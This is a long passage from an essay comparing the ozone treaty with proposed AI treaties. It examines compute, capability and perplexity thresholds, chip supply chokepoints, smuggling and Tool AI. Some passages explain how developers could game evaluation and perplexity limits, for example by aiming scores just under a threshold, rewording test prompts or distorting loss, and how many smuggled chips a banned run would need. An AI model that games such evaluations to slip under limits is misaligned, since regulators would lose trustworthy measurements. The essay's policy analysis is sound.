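The first premise of the skeptical argument is therefore too strong. The treaty itself created some of the ozone conditions, and states have shown restraint without at least one of the others. A better version of the argument is that the negotiators in Montreal could create conditions only because others already existed. The trade bans had force because the early members included the largest producers and the markets that exporters like Korea needed, and the United States had its own reasons to be among them. Without such a group, nobody could have threatened or paid the countries outside the treaty.

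A condition that AI lacks is a task for negotiators if the states already willing to act could supply it in time. Poor inspection methods may be such a task, since a few governments can pay for better ones before any treaty exists. A missing condition is a barrier if supplying it would take the cooperation of the same states that refuse to join. Lacking several conditions at once is also worse than the sum of lacking each one alone, because a treaty that is weak in one respect has to be strong in another.

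## A controlled item that can be defined exactly

States don't need anyone's permission to write a definition, so it seems that those already willing to act could write one on their own. The ozone negotiators defined the items they controlled in a table of eight substances.

### Eight chemicals and a sum

The 1987 text of the *Montreal Protocol* defines a controlled substance as a substance listed in Annex A, whether it exists alone or in a mixture. UNEP's *Annex A* lists two groups of substances with their ozone-depleting potentials (ODPs). Group I contains five CFCs, with an ODP of 1.0 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. Group II contains three halons, which do far more damage per kilogram, with ODPs of 3.0, 6.0 and 10.0. Each entry has a chemical formula, so a laboratory can test whether a drum contains a controlled substance.

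The limits did not apply to each chemical separately. A country multiplied the tonnes of each substance by its ODP and added up the results within each group:

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each substance × its ODP).

A country that made 100 tonnes of CFC-11 and 50 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986 therefore had a level of 100 × 1.0 + 50 × 0.8 = 140 ODP-weighted tonnes. The 50 percent cut would lower this to 70, which the country could meet, for example, by making up to 70 tonnes of CFC-11 and no CFC-113, or up to 87.5 tonnes of CFC-113 and no CFC-11. Governments could start with whichever uses were cheapest to replace, and the ozone layer would benefit about equally. They could not make extra halons by cutting CFCs, because each group had its own limit.

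People who apply the definition of a controlled item to the same facts must reach the same answer, or every dispute about compliance becomes a dispute about what the definition means. The quantity being controlled must also track the harm, or states can comply and still do the damage. Tonnes weighted by ozone-depletion potential (ODP) met both requirements, because the harm from a kilogram of CFC-11 does not depend on its owner's skill or purpose and did not grow as chemists learned more.

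The weights were not especially accurate. *ODP values* (2016), a factsheet on the numbers that countries use for reporting, compares them with later scientific estimates. For halon-1301 the treaty uses 10, while the factsheet lists estimates between 12 and 16. For carbon tetrachloride, which the parties added later, the treaty uses 1.1, and most of the estimates are below 0.85. The *Montreal Protocol* allows the parties to adjust the weights after a scientific review, but they left these two unchanged. The errors mattered less because the parties were aiming for zero, which is the same amount under any weights. A treaty that permits some amount of a controlled item forever depends much more on its weights.

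A list also covers only the substances it names. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* shows how the list grew from CFCs and halons to include carbon tetrachloride, methyl bromide, HCFCs and finally HFCs. But a CFC was still controlled when blended into something else, and *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), an amended text, also covers isomers, molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement. To evade the list, a producer had to bring a different chemical to market, which was slow, and scientists could then work out its effect on ozone.

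The treaty's rules sometimes depended on a chemical's purpose rather than its molecule, as in the exemption for raw materials, but for AI, purpose and skill matter in almost every case.

### Training compute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals for an AI treaty and found that most set a compute threshold. Some governments already use one. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and puts extra duties on its developer.

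The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A developer would need approval from inspectors before starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. Further training of an existing model could use at most 10²³ operations.

The draft defines its terms about as exactly as possible. A training run is any computation that optimizes a model's parameters, including reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards a model for good answers. Computers can store numbers at different levels of precision, so the draft counts operations in a standard 16-bit format or in the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. The MIRI researchers admit that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips, so they base the rule on speed. Any cluster faster than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025,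 would have to be in a monitored facility.

People do disagree about what to count, for instance whether the total should include computation after the main phase of training. A treaty can settle that by picking a rule. Given the rule, two honest engineers with the same records would get nearly the same number. (Whether anyone could check the records is a separate problem.)

Compute tracks harm much less well. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest threshold is 10²¹ operations and PauseAI's is 10²⁵, ten thousand times higher. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, which is why they chose a low threshold.

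Wherever the compute threshold is set, it also becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency grows about sixfold a year. According to the research group Epoch AI, the method is to place many models on one scale of ability, compare their scores with their training compute, and measure how much of the improvement the extra compute does not explain. MIRI's paper uses an older estimate of threefold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ / gᵗ operations after t years.

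| Years from now | Operations needed at 3× a year | Operations needed at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²² |

At the faster rate, after about 15 months developers could build such a model while staying below the EU's threshold, and after about two years and seven months they could do so while staying below the level at which MIRI's ban would apply. After five years, 16 H100s could train it in ten days at full rated speed, or perhaps three weeks in practice. MIRI's draft would leave a cluster of that size unmonitored.

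The five-year row is not a safe forecast, since both rates are averages over an uneven history. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. But the erosion is already visible. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The Biden administration's order on AI, since revoked, had set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ and would have missed them.

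A treaty could weight operations by the efficiency of the training method, as the Protocol weighted kilograms by ODP, but the weights would be harder to set. The ODP of CFC-11 is the same for every producer, and scientists can estimate it without asking any of them. The efficiency of a training method depends on code and data that companies keep secret, and it changes with every model. Inspectors would have to work out the weight again each time, mostly from how capable the model turned out to be.

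### Measured capability

A treaty could limit capability directly instead of compute. Capability is closer than compute to what people fear, so a limit on it should track the harm better. But it is difficult to find a measure of capability that everyone accepts.

Tests become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent in 2020 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 percent in 2025. Around 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93 percent, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. If a treaty written in 2020 had forbidden scores above 80 percent, the limit would have shown when models reached that level, but the test would have had little room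 for higher limits later. And in 2020 nobody could have known what a model that scored 80 percent would be able to do.

An index that combines many tests, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, stays useful longer because new tests can replace those on which models already score near the maximum. But its points don't correspond to a fixed amount of danger. A ten-point gain might bring the ability to design a pathogen, or it might only improve harmless skills such as making spreadsheets.

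Companies now want their models to score as high as possible on tests, but a treaty limit would also give them a reason to aim for scores just below it. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a test's prompts can shift the results significantly, so a developer might not need to cheat openly. They also report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is not the same as helping a novice make a weapon. Failing is therefore more informative than passing, but only if nobody has a reason to want the model to fail.

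Testing may also come too late, because inspectors can test a model only once it at least partly exists, and by then someone may be able to steal it. Models' abilities at AI research, which matter most for a runaway race, may be the hardest to test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

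### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure, perplexity, that falls somewhere between compute and ability. It measures how well a model that has finished only pretraining, the main phase of training, predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity, which engineers also call pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p over all tokens in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. If a model gave two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its log-perplexity on them would be (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04.

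*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should use this number to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a stated milestone. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These proposals are for companies, but a treaty could use the same number.

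The main advantage of a perplexity threshold is that better pretraining methods can't weaken it. If someone finds a way to get equally good predictions from a sixth of the compute, the new model may fall below a compute threshold, but it will have the same perplexity as the old one.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcoming the data and the idea of shared measures. But Kaplan objected that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and now accounts for much of what models can do. The evidence came from OpenAI's own models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet Faisal reports that they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. A rule barring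 models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. ODP-weighted tonnes never produced large ranking errors like this.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, describes the same problem over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart, although they came out almost three years apart. So a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss would have permitted most of the progress OpenAI made from 2023 to late 2025. This seems to me the most serious objection, because it applies even if every company is honest.

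Kaplan's other two objections are about incentives. According to the summary by 凤凰网科技, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), developers could adjust their training at almost no cost so that the loss looked worse but the model was no weaker. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to give models unintended aims. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

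Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a silly but clear example of gaming a perplexity limit. A developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would notice this, but they might have more trouble with a company that trained its model to predict several tokens at once, for what could be good reasons. Larsen and colleagues doubt that it would always be clear whether a company was gaming the limit.

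Comparing companies also takes care. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln p adding up to 120 for each, but one splits it into 120 tokens and the other into 160. Their scores are 1.0 and 0.75. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove the difference, and defenders of the proposal quickly answered that such adjustments are easy. I think they are right, and a neutral body could also supply a common set of test texts.

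Larsen and colleagues still favor a perplexity limit. They expect that others would catch the worst gaming and improve the standard over time, and they would address its neglect of reinforcement learning by adding further limits rather than rejecting this one. Kaplan would track loss alongside a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would probably track the danger more closely, but they would also leave much more room for legal dispute.

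### Research methods

A compute cap would not pause AI, as Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes, because data and algorithms would go on improving underneath it. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well. *Article VIII*, in the version on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers five kinds:

- improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, if they would make the models more capable or make AI more efficient to develop or use
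- ways to train models across many separate sites or on consumer hardware
- approaches to AI other than machine learning
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would classify each activity as banned or controlled, which means legal but monitored.

This resembles Annex A on paper, but Annex A lists molecules that already existed. MIRI's draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" as a broad set that includes model designs, training algorithms and the selection of data, and adds that new methods may appear. Whether a project belongs on the list depends on what its results would do for AI, which the researchers may not know when they start. Someone who finds a faster optimization method for weather forecasting may also have found a faster way to train language models. Article VIII leaves such cases to the international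 body, which could also change the categories.

The draft contains a more exact device, a whitelist. Training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques that the treaty's technical body had approved. Annex A banned only the substances it listed, whereas a whitelist makes any new technique illegal in large runs until it is approved. Inspectors could compare the training code with the list, but they would have no such check on a researcher who tried a new idea in experiments below the threshold.

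Scher and colleagues regard the research restrictions as unwelcome but necessary. If they are right, their treaty's exact limit of 10²⁴ operations depends on these more vaguely defined restrictions, because the limit works only while people aren't finding better ways to use those operations. The ozone negotiators never had to restrict chemistry research, because a cap on tonnes of CFC-12 still held if a company found a cheaper way to make it.

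### How often the parties would have to revise a limit

Supporters of thresholds can reasonably reply that the parties can revise them, as Montreal's parties did. How often an AI treaty would need revision depends on how much drift the parties would tolerate. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it halves every 4.6 months. If it falls threefold a year, it halves every 7.6 months.

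One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues review, by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, has the parties meet at least once a year to reconsider the threshold. At the faster rate, the threshold would be six times too loose after a year. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising thresholds as often as "every couple of months", which would keep them to about a third too loose. An adjustment to the ozone treaty takes effect only six months after the parties receive formal notice of it. At the faster rate, an AI threshold would become about 2.4 times too loose in that time.

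Perplexity limits could go out of date just as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. Models would cross that range in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with eleven months at the old one. The recent rate is based on less than a year of data and a small set of test texts from OpenAI's own code, so it may not last.

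A treaty could avoid constant votes by stating in its text that the compute threshold falls by a set factor every year. The factor would be hard to choose. After three years, a threshold that fell sixfold a year would be eight times lower than one that fell threefold. The parties would ban harmless work if the threshold fell too fast, or permit what they meant to prevent if it fell too slowly. Whatever the factor, the rule would reach progressively smaller developers, including some who had no part in the original bargain.

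MIRI's draft relies on officials instead. The head of its technical body could immediately change the compute thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. That council would start with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. So a government whose companies had just found a more efficient training method could keep the old threshold by vetoing the change. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, a large enough majority can bind the countries that vote against an adjustment.

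## A small number of producers

A limit has to apply to specific parties, and for CFCs in the United States the list of those parties was short. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives each company that made or imported CFCs in 1986 a baseline allowance for each chemical. For CFC-11, the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile lists 32.1 million kilograms for DuPont, 22.7 million for Allied-Signal, 21.7 million for Elf Atochem and 1.7 million for the American arm of the British company ICI.

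People usually call an industry concentrated when few firms make its product. A treaty's success also depends on how hard it would be for others to start making it. In the 1980s, few firms made CFCs, which made existing production easier to control, but new producers could have started fairly easily.

### The CFC makers

DuPont was the largest CFC producer. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). In late 1986 it still made 20 to 25 percent of the world's CFCs (Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, 1986, *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*). CNN Money (1988) also lists Allied-Signal in the United States, ICI in England, Hoechst in West Germany and Asahi Glass in Japan as big makers. ICI was one of the industry's leaders, but its small American allowance suggests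 that it was stronger outside the United States. Thirteen CFC producers were among the founders of two joint programs for testing replacement chemicals in 1987 and 1988 (Falkner, 2005, *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*), which fits Solomon's recollection of perhaps a dozen companies.

Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each firm's share and adding the results. One divided by that sum gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. Suppose DuPont had 25 percent of the CFC market and twelve other firms had 6.25 percent each. The sum is 0.25² + 12 × 0.0625² = 0.109, and 1 / 0.109 is about 9. The real shares of the other twelve were unequal, which would lower this number, while counting makers in countries such as the Soviet Union would raise it a little.

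CFC production also involved few governments. *International Aspects of Restrictions on Ozone-Depleting Substances* (McDonald 1989), a study for the US Department of Energy, gives the 1986 output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 by companies that reported to the industry's trade association. Of 749,000 tonnes, half came from the European Community and just under a third from the United States. Japan made roughly half of the rest. The Community and the United States therefore had authority over about four-fifths of the reported total, which excludes the Soviet Union and China because they did not report.

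Newcomers faced few technical barriers to competing with these companies, because making CFCs requires only simple reactions. *Technology Trends in CFC and Halons Replacement* (Ferguson, Muir and Young, 1990) describes CFCs as relatively easy to make cheaply in bulk. Shipping cost a lot compared with the price of the product, so companies built plants near large markets, and a country with growing demand was a natural place for a new plant. Formosa Plastics in Taiwan planned to start production in 1989. In 1987 reported output grew by less than 2 percent in both the United States and the European Community, but by 36 percent in the rest of the world, which accounted for 50,000 of the 58,000 tonnes added that year.

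Illegal production of CFC-11 in the 2010s showed how low the technical barrier was. According to UNEP's *Annex II*, a summary of expert presentations to the parties in 2019, a small plant with minimal equipment can make 100 to 2,000 tonnes of low-grade CFC-11 a year. Owners of some existing HCFC or HFC plants could instead make it with spare capacity. The experts estimated production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2017. Even the lower figure would have required at least 20 small plants, so the experts doubted that such plants had made all of it.

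The CFC industry was easy to enter in 1986, but within a few years the treaty had made it hard for newcomers in developed countries to enter legally. It set each country's production limit as a share of its 1986 output, so a developed country that had made no CFCs that year had a limit of zero unless another party transferred some of its own allowance. McDonald describes an exception for plants that were already under construction in September 1987 and were finished by the end of 1990. The parties also discouraged exports of CFC-making technology to countries outside the treaty. Developing countries that joined had more freedom to build plants, though existing producers could make extra CFCs to supply them.

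### Control at the factory gate

Far more people used CFCs than made them. According to Falkner, the users ranged from small refrigeration repair businesses to large electronics manufacturers, and were too varied to coordinate their response to the treaty as the producers did. Less than 2 percent of CFCs and halons escaped during production, according to McDonald. Most emissions came from use, testing and disposal by people whom no government could realistically monitor. The negotiators therefore controlled how much each country produced, consumed and traded, instead of regulating users directly.

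A year before the treaty, the British trade official Ambler (1986) wrote *An Assessment of the Economic Costs of Alternative Regulatory Strategies* for a UN workshop. Ambler noted that enforcement generally costs least where there are few producers, and that the CFC industry had few. A cap on production would also spare officials from deciding who should get the remaining CFCs, because the price would rise and the users who valued them least would give them up first.

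Capping production works only if it doesn't matter who ends up with the product. A kilogram of CFC-12 did the same damage to the ozone layer whether it had cooled a hospital or propelled hairspray. If a treaty capped the production of AI chips and let the market allocate them, the price of computing would rise, and universities might well be priced out before the companies that train the most capable models. The cap would slow those companies somewhat, but it would favor training such models over other uses, and that is the use that worries people most.

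So a treaty that controls chips at the factory also has to follow them to their users, whereas the Montreal Protocol could be enforced without tracing every can of hairspray. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require finding the chips that companies have already sold, tracking each new one from the factory, and monitoring what the chips are used for. Investigators would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

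### The AI industry, layer by layer

A frontier model depends on a long supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make the processors that Nvidia and others design. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to each processor feed it data fast enough to keep it in use. Cloud providers install the chips in data centers, where developers train and run their models.

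| Layer | Main suppliers in 2026 | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, then Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei | United States, China |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba and Huawei in China | United States, China |
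| Frontier models | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Chinese developers some months behind | United States, China |
| *CFCs in 1986, for comparison* | *DuPont and about a dozen others* | *United States, Western Europe, Japan* |

The lower layers of the AI supply chain are more concentrated than CFC production ever was. Measured as an equivalent number of equal-sized firms, CFC production had about nine, while EUV machine production has one and high-bandwidth memory can't have much more than three. Competition among chip designers matters less than it seems, because Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all depend heavily on TSMC. A chokepoint is a stage with so few suppliers that controlling them is enough to control everything downstream.

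These layers are also far harder to enter than CFC production was. CFC-11 could be made in a small plant with minimal equipment, while ASML and its partners spent about two decades turning EUV lithography from a research project into a machine chipmakers could use in production.

The model layer also has few leading companies, but the leaders change quickly. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was founded only in 2023, yet its Kimi K3.1 Pro is ahead of every other open-weight model on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

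Building data centers wouldn't delay a newcomer much either. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale one, which would use roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, is twelve months. Finke therefore recommends that a country leaving an AI treaty should have to give only four months' notice, because with a longer notice period the signatories would still be bound by the treaty while an outsider with enough chips caught up.

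That recommendation assumes that the outsider can get the chips, without which its data center would be useless. Much of the apparent concentration among AI developers comes from concentration in the chip supply, and would last only as long as somebody controlled who could buy chips.

### Models that no longer need a producer

Controlling producers would not restrict the use of open-weight models that have already been released. CFC users depended on producers because they kept running out. A spray can empties in weeks, and an air conditioner leaks and needs refilling, so a halt in production eventually reached every user. An open-weight model is a file that doesn't wear out with use and costs almost nothing to copy, so people who hold copies would notice little if its developer went out of business.

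By late 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the strongest closed ones by some months, but many companies found them good enough. In November the Republican chairs of two US House committees complained that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. A treaty body would have little hope of recalling such models worldwide if the US government has trouble keeping a rival's models out of American companies.

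Users still need chips to run a downloaded model, but not many. The 100-billion-parameter model described earlier takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to produce a page or two of text. An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so at full speed it could do this in a fifth of a second, although holding the model in memory would take several such chips. Chip controls could limit how many copies run at once, but they could do little about a small group that needs only one copy.

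Downloaded models normally become less important as newer ones overtake them. Under a treaty that halted frontier development, the open-weight models already in circulation would stay close to the best that anyone could legally build. They would also give a secret project a head start. MIRI's draft allows up to 10²³ operations of further training, which about 30 H100s could do in 100 days at 40 percent of their rated speed, a fairly typical rate.

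Timing therefore matters more for AI than it did for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol could still reduce the use of CFCs after they had been on sale for more than fifty years. A limit on AI models has to apply before a dangerous model's weights become public, because controlling the producer afterwards does very little to limit that model's use. A later limit could still prevent the next model, which may matter most to people who mainly fear superintelligence.

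### How well the chip chokepoint holds

Governments already restrict exports at this chokepoint. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, changing the rules repeatedly, and the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines there. These controls give some idea of how well a treaty's chip restrictions might work.

Smuggling is one weakness. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). Huang also said that Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by the company. If both are right, a producer can obey the law and still lose track of its product once resellers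 have it, which would weaken the case for policing only the producers.

The larger the training runs a treaty is meant to stop, the more smuggling it can tolerate. At 40 percent of its rated speed, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 29,000 chips, which at 2025 prices cost around $900 million. Smugglers would struggle to move that many unnoticed, and their customer would have to power and cool them all in one place or connect several sites. But a run of 10²⁴ operations, where the ban in MIRI's draft begins, would take only about 290 chips, which would cost around $9 million and fit in fewer than 40 servers.

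DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, falls in between. Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, equivalent to some 1,200 chips running for 100 days. As training methods become more efficient, developers can also train more capable models with the same number of smuggled chips. The chokepoint is therefore effective at stopping the largest projects but not at enforcing a low threshold, which is a problem for anyone who thinks only a low threshold is safe.

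China's own chip industry is a slower but probably more serious problem. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them without EUV machines by exposing the silicon several times with older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. That has kept China behind in both quality and quantity, but a government that cares enough can cover the extra cost. China is also working on its own memory and lithography machines. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that supply chain bottlenecks are more likely to loosen the longer an agreement takes.

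The export controls may speed this up. A country could escape the Montreal Protocol's trade bans by joining the treaty, as South Korea did, but the United States has made no comparable offer to China. China cannot regain access to the best chips by promising to train smaller models, so its obvious response is to make its own.

A treaty could guarantee chips to every member that accepted monitoring. China would then have less reason to pay for an inferior supply of its own, although it might keep one as insurance in case the treaty collapsed. The offer would be most attractive to China while its chips were still clearly worse. Once China can make enough good chips, controlling ASML and TSMC will no longer be enough to control the world's supply, and China will have to cooperate too.

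### Pausing a handful of labs

The EA Forum reply is correct that a few labs would be fairly easy to pause, in administrative terms. The US government could easily identify every American company at the frontier, and the Chinese government could do the same at home. Ambler's observation about the cost of enforcement applies to three AI developers at least as well as to a dozen chemical companies.

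Having few producers can also advance an agreement before any government acts. DuPont publicly supported international limits in 1986 and, according to Falkner, "single-handedly destroyed" the industry's united front against them, which one company among thousands could not have done. The proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged in late 2026 on how to measure and limit models may be the start of something similar, but neither company has stopped training, and an agreement between them would not bind Moonshot or Alibaba.

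The number of governments matters more for an agreement than the number of labs, because a company stops when its own government makes it stop. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Those estimates may be too short, since trailing developers learn partly from the leaders and might slow down once the leaders stopped, but a pause by American companies alone would still gain only months.

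Two governments, those of the United States and China, are still a small number. The ozone talks were also largely between two parties, the United States and the European Community, which disagreed for years and accused each other of protecting their own industries. But they were military allies, and neither thought the other might use a lead in refrigerants against it. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing makes an agreement on AI harder to reach, but it would be harder still if twenty countries could build frontier models.

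Chip controls would have to keep the number of producers small. A pause of a few months could rely on today's developers' lead over everyone else. A pause of several years would need the United States and China to jointly control the chip supply, including the chips China makes for itself.

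## Safe substitutes

Producers are likely to fight a limit that leaves them with nothing to sell, but the CFC makers could sell other chemicals. A good substitute does the same job as the product it replaces, without the property that causes the harm. The companies that must switch also need to be able to profit from it, because they have no reason to stop resisting if only their competitors gain.

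### How industry replaced CFCs

A refrigerator moves heat by letting a liquid evaporate inside the cabinet and condensing the vapor outside it. Any fluid that boils at a suitable temperature can do this, provided it isn't toxic, flammable or corrosive. The process doesn't need chlorine, the element in CFCs that destroys ozone. Chemists could therefore look for molecules that worked like CFCs in a refrigerator without destroying ozone in the stratosphere.

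HCFCs still damage the ozone layer, but much less than CFCs do. They contain hydrogen as well as chlorine, and the hydrogen allows most of the gas to break down before it reaches the stratosphere. HCFC-22 has an ozone depletion potential (ODP) of 0.055, so a kilogram does about one-eighteenth as much damage as a kilogram of CFC-12. HFCs contain no chlorine and have an ODP of zero. One of them, HFC-134a, replaced CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners.

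In 1987, substitutes were ready for some uses of CFCs but not others. Many home air conditioners already ran on HCFC-22, and American spray cans had used hydrocarbon gases or hand pumps since the 1978 ban. Chemists knew of HFC-134a, but companies began making it in bulk only around 1990, after the treaty had given them a market. While CFCs were legal and cheap, few customers would have paid more for a replacement. Electronics makers, who had cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, later found that they could use water-based cleaners or solder in a way that made cleaning unnecessary.

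According to Sunstein, DuPont changed its position in 1986, apparently after progress on substitutes, though he says the reasons remain unclear. American producers probably expected to have an advantage over foreign ones in the new chemicals. The blog essay *Lessons from Ozone* says DuPont announced workable substitutes only shortly after the treaty was signed. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can support limits once its laboratory results look good, years before it has a product to sell.

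HFCs solved the ozone problem but turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. *Lessons from Ozone* describes the switch as trading an acute crisis for a contribution to a chronic one. That description is slightly misleading, because CFCs warm the climate too. By the treaty's weights, a kilogram of HFC-134a warms the climate as much as 1,430 kilograms of carbon dioxide, compared with 10,900 for a kilogram of CFC-12, a reduction of 87 percent. But demand for cooling kept growing, and the treaty put no limit on HFCs for almost thirty years. When the parties added limits in 2016, scientists estimated that the cuts would avoid up to 0.4°C of warming by 2100.

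HFCs do not deplete the ozone layer, which was the negotiators' concern, but they are potent greenhouse gases. An AI substitute could have a similar flaw if it reduced one danger of AI but left another unchanged or made it worse.

### Tools that are narrow or closely supervised

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes replacing the most dangerous kind of AI with Tool AI. Aguirre sees the danger in the combination of autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence. A program that plays Go better than any person is highly capable but has almost no generality, and a general chatbot has little autonomy if a person approves its every step. Aguirre would allow very capable systems as long as they did not combine all three properties at or above the level of the best humans.

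When Aguirre wrote this in March 2025, most commercial systems still lacked at least one of the three. That is less true now that companies sell general models that can do a skilled person's day of work on their own. Switching to Tool AI would therefore mean withdrawing or limiting products that customers already use, as well as giving up future ones.

Microsoft's security model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash suggests that a narrow model can replace a general one for most of a job. The newsletter *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that it handles 90 percent of routine scanning for software vulnerabilities and leaves the hardest 10 percent to GPT-5.4, a general model from OpenAI. The combined system scores 96 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code, and costs half as much as its GPT-5.4 predecessor. But it still needs a general model for the hardest cases, and a ban on general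 models would remove it.

A narrow tool isn't necessarily safe. A model that finds software vulnerabilities for a defender can also find them for an attacker. Limiting a model to a narrow task mainly protects against loss of control, since a system that only reads code has few ways to pursue unintended goals. It protects much less against misuse when the task itself is dangerous.

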